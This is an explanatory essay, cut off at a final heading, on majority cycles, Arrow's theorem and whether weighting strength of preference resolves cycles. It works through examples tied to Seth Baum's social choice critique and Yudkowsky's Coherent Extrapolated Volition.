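# Using strength of preference to resolve majority cycles, and Yudkowsky's argument about weak and strong preferences

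## How majority votes can go in a circle

A majority cycle occurs when majorities of a group prefer option A to option B, B to C, and C to A. It takes at least three people and three options. The group then has no clear winner, because whichever option it adopts, most members would prefer a specific alternative. Social choice theorists, who study how to derive a group's decisions from its members' views, have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century. One proposed remedy is to count how strongly people prefer one option to another, as well as which one they prefer.

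In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum mentions this remedy while asking whether an AI could simply follow society's combined ethical views. He sees a hint of it in a 2004 remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a strong preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak preference of 60%. The underlying problem is much older than AI and can arise in any committee.

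### Three people and three options

Baum illustrates the problem with three people, X, Y and Z, who each rank three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

In a vote between A and B, A wins two to one because X and Z both rank it higher. B beats C by the same margin, with the support of X and Y. Although A beats B and B beats C, A loses to C, because Y and Z both rank C above A. Each option therefore wins one vote and loses one. An option's loss to another in a majority vote between the two is called a pairwise defeat.

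The Marquis de Condorcet published the discovery in 1785. According to Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), it was then forgotten for nearly 150 years, until Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950.

Each voter in the table has consistent preferences. X, for example, prefers A to B, B to C and also A to C. The circle appears only when the preferences of X, Y and Z are combined. *The Australian Vote* (2025) traces the cycle to "an impasse within the voters' own choices" rather than to the method of voting on pairs, since the impasse lies hidden in any procedure that asks people to rank candidates.

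Committees often hide the impasse by voting in stages. If this committee votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins in the end, and if it starts with A against C, B wins. So long as everyone votes sincerely, whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome.

No rule that treats the people alike and the options alike can single out a winner from these three rankings without a lottery. Each option has one first place, one second place and one third place. Suppose we rename the options, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. X's ranking becomes the one Y had, Y's becomes the one Z had, and Z's becomes the one X had, so the group still holds the same three rankings. A rule that had picked A would now have to pick B, because the options were renamed, and also A, because the three rankings are the same. To be consistent, the rule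 must declare a three-way tie or use a lottery.

Every margin in Baum's table is a single vote, so the sizes of the majorities can't help to choose a winner. Real cycles are rarely so symmetrical. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, in which Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. A natural response is to disregard the narrowest result, which makes Hutchinson the winner, and several established rules do choose Hutchinson. But such rules do not always agree. Todd and Volić compared their own method with three older ones in 16 elections where no candidate beat all the others, and it picked the same winner as the older methods in only six. Margins also don't measure how much voters cared. Manigo's margin over Hutchinson shows only that 46 more people preferred Manigo to Hutchinson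 than the reverse.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking shows the order in which a person prefers the options, but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Suppose two colleagues, Ann and Ben, are choosing where to have lunch. Ann likes the noodle bar only slightly more than the café, and she dreads the canteen. Ben badly wants noodles and only slightly prefers the café to the canteen. Both would rank the noodle bar first, the café second and the canteen third, so their ballots would be identical.

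To record the difference, each of them could give every option a number. Ann might write 100 for the noodle bar, 95 for the café and 0 for the canteen, while Ben writes 100, 5 and 0. These numbers form a strength scale if the differences between them measure strength of preference, meaning how much more the person favours one option than another. On this scale, Ann's preference for the café over the canteen (95 points) is nineteen times as strong as her preference for the noodle bar over the café (5 points). The zero has no special meaning, because adding 50 to all three of Ann's numbers would leave the differences unchanged.

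Ben prefers noodles to the café by 95 points and Ann prefers them by 5, but these scores alone don't show that Ben's preference is stronger. The range of 0 to 100 is arbitrary. Ben may hardly mind where lunch takes place, in which case his whole scale could cover less than the first five points of Ann's. Each scale describes only one person's preferences, so comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires a separate judgment.

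### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had studied particular voting methods. Arrow, in a 1951 book that he wrote as a graduate student in economics, began at the other end and asked which methods could meet a short list of reasonable requirements. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five:

- The procedure must work for any combination of rankings that people might hold.
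- It must always return a ranking for the group, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. This is the independence condition, known in full as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

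Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two people, no procedure meets all five requirements. Majority voting on pairs meets all but the second, which it fails in Condorcet's case. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that any procedure that meets the other four requirements will, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle through all the options. Replacing majority voting with another such procedure therefore does not remove the problem.

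The independence condition is the hardest of the five to grasp, and it matters most for what follows. Suppose that X, Y and Z change their minds about B and now hold the rankings B, A, C for X, C, A, B for Y, and B, C, A for Z. X still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A, so under the condition the group must rank A and C as it did before. But in Baum's table X ranked B between A and C, whereas in the new ranking A is directly above C. The wider gap in the table might be a faint sign that X felt more strongly about A and C the first time. Under the condition, the group cannot use this sign, so Barbaro and Kurella describe the condition as disregarding strength of preference altogether.

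Arrow's theorem covers procedures that receive only rankings, so it excludes direct information about strength of preference even before its requirements apply. Arrow excluded this information deliberately, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to the utility of another. Economists use "utility" for the numbers on something like a strength scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow's objection would stand even if someone could measure the strengths, since on this view nothing settles how strong one person's preference must be to make up for another person's opposite preference. Anyone who rejects that view can accept the theorem and still look for a procedure that compares strengths between people, because the theorem does not cover such procedures.

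### How often cycles occur

If people ranked options at random, cycles would be fairly common. With three people and three options, each person can hold any of six rankings, which makes 216 combinations. Twelve of these, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle. The chance of a cycle rises to roughly 8.8% for a very large group, and increases further as options are added.

Cycles are much rarer in actual electorates than in random rankings. In the broadest recent count, Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with more than 424,000 respondents. They turned respondents' ratings of parties or candidates, given on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like, into rankings and compared every pair by majority vote. None of the 212 parliamentary elections lacked a winner because of a cycle. One of the 41 presidential elections did, Peru in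 2011, but that cycle disappeared once they weighted the respondents to correct for groups under-represented in the survey. They also looked for cycles lower in the order, among options that another party or candidate had beaten. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle, or 0.06%, which is less than a hundredth of the rate for random rankings.

Surveys are indirect evidence, and the method required some guesswork. Where a respondent had rated one party and left another blank, Barbaro and Kurella assumed a preference for the first, although filling the blanks with median ratings made no real difference to the results. Actual ballots give similar results. Todd and Volić looked for elections in which no candidate beat all the others, and found 2 among 538 American elections, 14 among 1,070 Scottish council elections and none among 328 Australian ones, or 0.8% overall.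 One of the two American cases was the Oakland election. The other was for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021, where the three margins in the cycle were 225, 73 and 15 votes in an electorate of about 10,000.

Black's 1948 result may explain why there are so few cycles. He showed that they cannot occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a single line, such as left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from that voter's favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Baum's table doesn't fit this pattern. On a line, nobody would rank the middle option last, but X ranks C last, Y ranks A last and Z ranks B last, so none of the options can be the middle one.

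Large electorates also always contain some people who do not fit the line. Barbaro and Kurella argue that these electorates are protected from cycles because voters rank the middle option last less often than its neighbours. In their Dutch sample for 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by 376 to 368. Both margins were narrow, but only about 5% of respondents held the ranking that would have done most to create a cycle, with GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last.

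Cycles are easier to find outside mass elections. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) lists reported cases from the Swedish parliament, the Norwegian national assembly and the US House of Representatives. In the House case, the political scientist William Riker argued that amendments to a 1953 agricultural spending act had formed a cycle. More than a quarter of the 22,309 internet polls that Todd and Volić analysed had no option that beat all the others, though some of these will be ties, which are common when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of material, including sports results, and reports that one option beat all the others in 86% of cases. For rankings of cities the share was only 37%, and in another 28% at least one city lost to no other.

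So the remedy would rarely be needed for choosing which party should govern. It might matter more for a choice among many options that can't be ordered along a single line. A society's ethical views could well be of that kind, but none of these counts included them.

### The remedy and its three questions

Blackorby and Bossert think the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use richer information about people's well-being, including comparisons between people. Baum suggests a similar approach to the cycle. The group would ask each person how strongly they prefer one option to another, as well as how they rank the options, and let a strong preference on one side outweigh slight preferences on the other. For example, if X and Y only slightly prefer B to C, while Z strongly prefers C, then C might be the best choice even though it loses that vote.

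To use strength of preference, the group needs a rule for combining the strengths into one decision. It also has to measure how strongly each person holds a view, which ranked ballots don't record, and compare those strengths between people, which Arrow thought made no sense.

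## Yudkowsky's argument of 2004: a weak majority against a strong minority

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) assumes, unlike Arrow, that a capable enough AI could weigh one person's wishes against another's. He asks what goal to give an AI powerful enough to shape everyone's future. He does not want programmers to give it their own moral principles, because they might get the principles wrong and, in his view, they "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He proposes that the AI instead work out what humanity would want, and act on that where people's wishes agree.

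What people want can differ from what they ask for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and still hands him box A has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the choice Fred would make if he knew better, and "extrapolation" for the process of working it out. For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The parts of the answer that people agree on are humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

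Yudkowsky imagines the AI using a detailed model of each person's mind instead of a ballot, presumably to determine how strongly that person holds a view. He offers no method for doing this and no common unit for the results.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three quantities that can make an extrapolation a poor guide to action. He warns that they are "ad hoc" and that he will probably replace them.

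Spread is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain indignantly if you didn't. No action will then satisfy you, however well the AI can predict your reactions. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree once someone explained it, at a medium distance you would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

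Spread, muddle and distance don't measure how much a person cares. Someone can be muddled about something and still care strongly about it.

### The 60% and the 10%

Yudkowsky writes that coherence reflects the "balance, concentration, and strength" of people's volitions and "is not a simple question of a majority vote". A "strong, unmuddled preference" of 10% of humanity might therefore counter a "minor, muddled preference" of 60%. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and when they back their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". It falls as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less.

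That last phrase covers both strong emotion and settled philosophy, and a person can have one without the other. A father who panics about a new road outside his daughter's school has a strong emotion. A retired judge who has opposed the death penalty for forty years may feel calm about it but has a settled philosophy. Both would add to coherence, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. Only the father's case clearly involves strength of preference. The judge may have a strong preference too, but the phrase refers to how firmly the judge's reasons support it.

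Yudkowsky gives no formula either. The simplest one would add up the strengths on each side. In a group of a hundred people, if the 60 in the majority have an average strength of 1, their total is 60, and the 10 in the minority outweigh them if the minority's average is more than 6. If muddle halves the majority's weight, its total falls to 30 and the minority needs an average of just over 3. If muddle removed five-sixths of the majority's weight, the sides would be level even if the minority cared no more than the majority did. The result in the example could therefore depend as much on the majority's preference being "muddled" as on its being "minor".

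Yudkowsky does not describe the other 30%. If they are indifferent, the thresholds don't change. If they all side with an unmuddled majority at a strength of 1, the minority needs a strength of more than 9. If they all side with the minority at a strength of 1, it needs just over 3. These figures all assume that everyone's strength of preference can be measured in the same unit.

### Why a "no" weighs more than a "yes"

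Simple addition treats support and opposition alike, which Yudkowsky did not intend. "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence," he writes. The AI would need less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. Muddle, spread and distance would also weaken a preference to "do this" faster than a preference that says "don't".

In Yudkowsky's example, our distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) saw a similarity between Yudkowsky's rule and his own plan for safe AI, which gives unhappiness more weight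 than happiness when it combines people's feelings. But Yudkowsky's rule concerns objections rather than feelings, and people can object to things that would never make them unhappy.

Because of the asymmetry, a strong minority can "counter" a majority more easily by blocking a change than by forcing one. In a village of a hundred people, say, sixty mildly want to fell an old tree for parking, at a strength of 1 each, ten want to keep it, at a strength of 7 each, and the rest don't mind. If the village simply adds the strengths, the ten win by 70 to 60 and the tree stays. If the ten want the tree felled and the sixty want to keep it, the ten win again by 70 to 60, and the tree comes down. But if opposition to a change counts double, the tree stays in both cases, because the ten block the felling by 140 to 60 in the first and the sixty block it by 120 to 70 in the second.

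So when Yudkowsky writes that 10% might counter 60%, he may mean only that the AI would not act on the majority's wish, without having to do what the minority wanted instead. If people's volitions were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to shut down safely. Hibbard doubted that this was as cautious as it sounds. He expected the extrapolation to fail, and pointed out that nothing would then stop other people from building powerful AI on some other plan.

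### How far the passage is a remedy for cycles

The 2004 passage concerns a single wish that some people support and others oppose, whereas a majority cycle needs at least three options. Yudkowsky does not mention cycles, and Baum claims only that the remedy is "hinted at" in the passage.

Yudkowsky does hint at the principle behind Baum's remedy. He lets a minority outweigh a majority because the minority cares more, which requires comparing how much different people care. But he does not explain how to choose among three options, and two of his rules would cause trouble if a group used them for that.

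The first is the extra weight for objections. Suppose Baum's three people each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third, and that option A is already in force. Y and Z would each prefer to replace it with C, by one point, and X prefers to keep it, by two. Support and opposition are equal, so if a "no" weighs more than a "yes", A stays. A move from A to B fails too, because only Y wants it. Similarly, B would stay if the group had started with B, and C if it had started with C. The group would stop going in a circle only because it could not leave the option it began with, so whoever chose the starting point would also choose the result.

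The discount for muddle could bring back a cycle. Yudkowsky asks for volitions that are unmuddled "in the domain of agreement", so a person's view might count in full on one pair of options and at half weight on another. With the points above, each pair of options is tied at 2 to 2. Suppose that X, Y and Z are each muddled about how their first choice compares with their last, so that this preference counts as 1 point instead of 2. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, so the group has a cycle even though it counted everyone's strength of preference. To use the 2004 passage as Baum suggests, the group would have to drop the discount for muddle or apply it equally to all of a person's preferences.

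Yudkowsky later discussed using strength of preference to break a cycle within one person's preferences. The discussion is in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later account of the proposal on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help would be to find out how much the person would enjoy each pizza and serve the most enjoyable. Others would be to offer all three at once, let the person choose the toppings, or explain the cycle and ask what the person wants done about it. Measuring enjoyment in this case requires no comparison between people, and he does not extend the idea to a group.

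### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Two days after he wrote the rules on coherence, Yudkowsky changed his mind about where they belonged. He left both the rules and the correction in the published essay. He worried that the rules would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to improve. If each change needed a compromise among everyone's weighted wishes, people would rarely agree on a large change. They could hardly even remove the need for compromise, because that would also take a compromise.

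Yudkowsky therefore wanted a "sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite the AI's whole procedure. He demoted the rules on coherence and influence to "auxiliary dynamics", meaning features that might make a future pleasant to live in. The first procedure could include them only if they did not interfere with rewriting it. Baum quotes the comparison of 60% with 10% without mentioning that it illustrates one of these demoted rules.

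Elsewhere in the essay Yudkowsky often writes as though a plain majority would decide. He considers a world in which 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation, and calls it "a real possibility" that they would vote to exclude the other 20% from the next version of the procedure. He refuses to prevent this with a list of rights, because the programmers would be imposing their own views on humanity. He does not consider how strongly the 20% would object. If the AI added up strengths of preference, the 20% would prevail if they cared, on average, more than four times as much as the 80%.

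Yudkowsky's later account, on Arbital, again makes strength of preference central. He writes that the result is "not necessarily a majority vote", since a few people with a strong preference might counterbalance many with a weak one. For example, he expects that most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. In this example the minority's preference does more than stop the AI from acting, because it gets the animals protected.

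Yudkowsky relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", which was originally a way to make decisions when unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory has delegates with a limited amount of influence, and they can use most of it on the questions that matter most to them. Yudkowsky had suggested a similar idea in 2013, in the comments under *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post about Arrow's theorem on the forum LessWrong. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend, so that nobody can outweigh everyone else by having enormous preferences. He added that people should perhaps be able to pay to prevent an option as well as to bring one about, which would still allow for the "no" of 2004.

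Counting strength does not always favour a decent minority. On Arbital, Yudkowsky also imagines that 90% of people would enjoy ruling over artificial beings so much that they would outweigh even a strongly opposed 10%. As a tentative safeguard, he suggests using the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project to approve or reject the outcome. If it is rejected, the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes again, but leave out any part of a person that would disregard others if it had the power.

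In 2023 he added a warning about spiteful minorities, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, the bargaining starts from what would happen if a random participant became dictator. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to make a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome would be good. Without a bargain, the other 99% face a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, so on average they would lose slightly. They would do better to let the 1% use all the world's resources in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining must not start from a random dictator. He still lets strong preferences count, but how much a minority can extract with them depends on what happens if the bargaining fails.

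Where people's wishes don't cohere at all, Yudkowsky would mostly have the AI leave the matter alone. It should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but it should not interfere with their pizza toppings. This is a reasonable way to treat a cycle over pizza toppings, but it is less helpful to a group that has to adopt one option for everybody.

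### Who decides how to count

Baum brings up cycles as part of a wider argument that programmers cannot avoid ethical choices by handing them to society. Society has no single combined view for an AI to discover. Someone must first settle three matters, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

The question of standing is whose views count. Yudkowsky starts from the people alive today, which leaves out all other animals and future generations, who could vastly outnumber the living. On Arbital he defends this boundary because it is simple and includes everyone in the current political process. A comment under the article lists other starting points that people could argue for just as well, including counting all humans who have ever lived and weighting people by their present influence in the world.

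Measurement is the problem of finding out what each person's views are. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates in these studies run from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Baum attributes much of the variation to differences in the researchers' procedures. An AI that extrapolated people's views would face further choices of this kind, such as whether to imagine people reflecting alone or together. Yudkowsky preferred together, hoping that social forces would make people nicer, while Baum points to groupthink and favouritism towards one's own group. Baum also thinks that longer reflection doesn't always lead to a better result. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded through reasoning that having children is wrong, and humanity would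 end if everyone acted on that view.

Aggregation is the problem of how to combine people's views, such as those of the 60% and the 10%. Someone has to decide whether strength counts, how far to discount muddle, and how much more a "no" should weigh than a "yes". In the arithmetic above, halving a muddled majority's weight cut the minority's threshold from 6 to 3. Baum argues that designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because these decisions determine how the AI would figure it out. He compares them to the question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote.

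In his Google Scholar searches, Baum found only one earlier paper that discussed social choice in connection with Yudkowsky's proposal, and he says it did so only briefly. That paper, Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), shares its main title with the 2004 essay. Tarleton recommends the proposal over programming a specific moral theory into an AI, and describes parts of it that remain underspecified. Social choice had also come up on LessWrong, where lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that the proposal escapes Arrow's theorem because brains encode how strong preferences are as well as how they rank. Another user, Wei Dai, replied that there would still be no obvious way to combine different people's scales.

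Yudkowsky's essay contains a possible reply to Baum. The programmers' procedure is only the first one, and it is mainly meant to work out what procedure people would want in its place. The programmers need not decide whether chimpanzees should count, for example, because humanity's extrapolated volition could admit them in the next round. Baum notes that women first gained the vote in the United States and elsewhere when men voted to give it to them. His comparison gives the reply some support, because it shows that a badly chosen electorate can correct itself, though the women had to wait until enough men agreed.

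Yudkowsky accepts part of Baum's point. He writes that the programmers "choose the starting point", and that different starting points might lead to different final procedures or all converge on the same one. He does not mind which, so long as the result is a good place to live. This narrows the disagreement. The first counting rule matters little if most reasonable starting points converge, but it could matter enormously if they don't. Neither Baum nor Yudkowsky has evidence on this, but Yudkowsky's example of a selfish 80% is a reason to side with Baum. Under a plain majority vote, the 80% could expel the other 20% in the first round and deny them a say in any later one. If strength of preference had counted from the start, the 20% might have stayed in.

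Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik return to the argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They agree with Seth Baum (a different author) that combining people's views only relocates the moral choices. They disagree on this point with Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide the alignment of AI with human values.

Baum and Slavkovik's main example is an AI that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War, from a social media site. Removing it has one consideration for it, the protection of children, and one against, the loss of a historical document. Keeping it has two for it, since the picture is historically important and in the public domain, and one against, the child's dignity. If the AI permits any option with at least two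 considerations for it, it must keep the photograph. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, the AI can neither remove the photograph nor keep it. Baum and Slavkovik are weighing moral considerations rather than votes, but a rule that gives great weight to people's objections has the same weakness. If one strong minority objects to removing the photograph and another objects to keeping it, the AI can't satisfy both by doing nothing, because the photograph would stay up.

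## Adding up strengths: when this removes a cycle and when it does not

Baum would use strength of preference without Yudkowsky's extra weight for objections or his discount for muddle. In Baum's example, X and Y prefer B to C only slightly and Z strongly prefers C, "in which case C might be the best option". He gives no formula. The simplest is to add up everyone's ratings of each option on a strength scale and choose the option with the highest total. This makes sense only if a point means the same on everyone's scale, which the examples here assume.

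### What Baum's example settles

Suppose that X, Y and Z keep the rankings that produced the cycle and give these ratings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Z | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 195 | 105 | 190 |

The ratings fit Baum's description. X prefers B to C by 5 points and Y does so by 10, while Z prefers C to B by 100. C therefore beats B by 85 points, although B would win a majority vote between them. But A has the highest total, 5 points more than C. Y prefers C to A by 90 points and Z does by only 5, which together are less than X's 100-point preference for A.

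If Z rates A at 50 instead of 95, A's total falls to 150 and C wins. Baum's description also fits this case, because it covers only how people feel about B and C. With the other ratings fixed, C wins whenever Z rates A below 90. Baum's information rules out B but doesn't determine whether A or C wins, so he was right to write "might".

Baum may have reasoned that C already beats A by two votes to one, so if strength of preference also lets C beat B, then C has beaten both rivals. But the group would then be counting votes for one pair and strengths for the other, with no reason to treat the pairs differently. To count strengths for every pair, the group needs to know how strongly each person feels about all three options.

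Adding up ratings can still leave a tie, even when every voter rates every option. If X, Y and Z, whose rankings form a cycle, each give 100 to their first choice, 50 to their second and 0 to their third, every option totals 150. The tie can break only if the voters don't all use the same three scores.

### Why totals cannot go in a circle

On X's scale, A is 95 points above B and B is 5 points above C, so A must be 100 points above C. The same is true of anyone who gives each option a single number, because

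(A − B) + (B − C) = A − C.

If we add up this equation for every member of the group, we get the same equation for the group's totals. In the example, A's lead over B is 90 points and B's lead over C is −85, so A's lead over C is 5. If A leads B and B leads C, both leads are positive, so their sum is positive and A leads C. C therefore cannot lead A, as a cycle would require. The same argument rules out cycles of any length for any number of people, although two options can still tie.

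The same reasoning provides a test for strengths that people have stated in some other way. As Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, put it, the points gained round any loop of comparisons should equal the points lost. They compare this to exchange rates. If a euro buys 1.2 dollars and a dollar buys 150 yen, then a euro should buy 180 yen, or a trader could make money by changing currencies in a circle. When no such profit is possible, each currency has one consistent price. Similarly, when the gaps cancel out round every loop, each option has one consistent score. (Exchange rates multiply and gaps add, but taking logarithms turns one into the other.)

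The proof holds whether or not people's points are comparable. Suppose that X's whole scale covers only half as much strength of feeling as each of the other two people's scales, so the group should halve X's ratings. The totals become 145 for A, 102.5 for B and 190 for C, and C wins. Neither set of totals produces a cycle. Adding ratings always puts the options in some order, but the group must compare strength of feeling between people to know whether that order is right.

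### Strengths stated one pair at a time

A group could instead ask its members about two options at a time. Jiang and colleagues point out that most people find it harder to rate twenty films than to compare them in pairs. In *Collective transitivity in majorities based on difference in support*, Llamazares, Pérez-Asurmendi and García-Lapresta trace the idea of weighing opinions, rather than just counting them, to the Spanish mathematician Morales, who wrote in the 1790s.

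In the version they study, each voter divides one point between the two options in every pair. An even split means the voter is indifferent, and giving the whole point to one option means an absolute preference for it. The group adds up the points, and the option with more wins the pair.

These strengths can form a cycle. *A geometric examination of majorities based on difference in support* (Baron, Diss and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three voters who have the same rankings as X, Y and Z.

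| | Points for A against B | Points for B against C | Points for C against A | Sum round the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Second voter | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Third voter | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Group | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

Each pair has three points to win, so an option needs more than 1.5 to beat the other. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the group still has a cycle after counting everyone's strength of preference.

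None of the three voters is obviously confused. Each has a clear ranking and prefers their first choice to their last at least as strongly as their first to their second, or their second to their last. But their strengths do not add up. The second voter gives B 0.2 more than an even split against C, and gives C 0.3 more than an even split against A. On a single scale, B should then get 0.5 more than an even split against A, which makes a full point, but the voter gives it only 0.9. The first voter has a worse problem. This voter gives A a full point against B, and B a full point against C, and so has no way to show that the gap between A and C is twice as large.

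The last column of the table measures how far each voter's strengths are from fitting one scale. If they do fit, the amounts above and below an even split cancel out round the loop, and the voter's three numbers sum to 1.5. Three such voters would contribute 4.5 in total. But a cycle requires the group to give more than 1.5 points each to A against B, B against C and C against A, for a total of more than 4.5. So if everyone's strengths fit one scale, there can be no cycle. In the example, the voters' sums exceed 1.5 by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and this total excess of 0.8 makes a cycle possible.

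Ordinary majority voting is an extreme case of this method, in which everyone with a preference gives the whole point to one side. It treats every gap as equally large, so unsurprisingly the gaps don't add up.

A form with too low a maximum can have a similar effect, even if the people filling it in have consistent scales. Suppose X, Y and Z feel as they did in the first table, but they rate each pair separately on a form whose highest answer is "10 points or more", which the group counts as 10. X and Z then support A over B with 10 points each, and Y opposes them with 10, so A wins by 10. B beats C by 5, because X's 5 points and Y's 10 outweigh Z's 100, which now counts as only 10. C beats A by 5, because Y's 10 cancels X's 10 and Z adds 5, so the cycle returns.

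Yudkowsky's discount for muddle caused a cycle in the same way, by shrinking each person's largest gap but not the two smaller ones. A group can rely on strength of preference to prevent a cycle only if each person's strengths fit on a single scale and the group keeps the gaps in proportion when it adds them up.

### How large a win rules out a cycle

If people do state strengths pair by pair, the group could set a margin in advance and count one option as defeating another only if it leads by more than that margin. Otherwise the two would tie.

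In Baron and colleagues' example, A leads B by 0.8 points, B leads C by 0.6 and C leads A by 0.2. If an option must lead by more than 0.2 points to defeat another, C no longer defeats A, and A is the only undefeated option. If the required margin is 0.6, B also no longer defeats C, so A and C are both undefeated. At 0.8, all three options tie. A margin can therefore remove a cycle, but one that is too large leaves no single winner.

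The group has to choose the margin before it knows how people will vote. *Triple-acyclicity in majorities based on difference in support* (Llamazares and Pérez-Asurmendi, 2013) calculates how large the margin must be to exclude every cycle of three options. The required margin depends on how consistent each voter is. The first two rows of this table give the paper's results for a group of 300, and the third adds the case in which everyone's strengths fit one scale.

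| If a voter prefers A to B and B to C, the voter must | Largest possible sum round the loop, per voter | Margin needed | Points needed to win a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefer A to C, however slightly | just under 2.5 | 200 | more than 250 |
| prefer A to C at least as strongly as the weaker of those two preferences | 2 | 100 | more than 200 |
| prefer A to C by the two strengths added together | 1.5 | 0 | more than 150 |

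The margins follow from the sums round the loop. In the second row, if no voter's sum exceeds 2, then 300 voters can contribute at most 600 points. With a margin of 100, an option needs more than 200 points to win a pair. A cycle contains three such wins, so it would need more than 600 points and cannot occur. The other rows work in the same way.

Making voters more consistent does not help much unless their strengths of preference add up. Llamazares and Pérez-Asurmendi also considered voters who prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. Baron and colleagues' three voters all meet this condition, but a group of 300 such voters still needs a margin of 100 to guarantee that there is no cycle. Many groups would avoid a cycle with a much smaller margin, but one that wanted the guarantee would have to treat 199 points against 101 as a tie.

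Most groups would also want more than an absence of cycles. They would probably expect A to defeat C if A defeats B and B defeats C. With a required margin, A might only tie with C. Llamazares and colleagues proved that no margin below 299 can prevent this in a group of 300. Even a margin of 299 works only if voters are fairly consistent, for example if each voter's preference for A over C is at least as strong as the average of their preferences for A over B and B over C. An option would then need more than 299.5 of the 300 points to defeat another. The researchers conclude that the group needs "almost unanimous support", which makes the rule nearly useless for deciding anything controversial.

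Their proof relies on some odd voters, however. Suppose the margin is 100, and 200 people absolutely prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The other 100 are indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet absolutely prefer C to A. A gets 250 points against B, and B gets 250 against C, so A beats B and B beats C. But A gets exactly 200 against C, which is only a tie. The consistency conditions allow the 100 odd voters because they apply only when someone prefers A to B and B to C, and these voters are indifferent. On a strength scale, they would have to give all three options the same number, so they couldn't prefer C to A.

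If everyone's strengths fit one scale, the difficulty disappears. When A leads B by more than 100 and B leads C by more than 100, A leads C by more than 200, so A defeats C. The same holds for any other margin, including zero. The near-unanimity result is therefore a good reason to check that strengths collected pair by pair add up, but it is not an objection to adding up people's ratings.

### The cyclic part of a result

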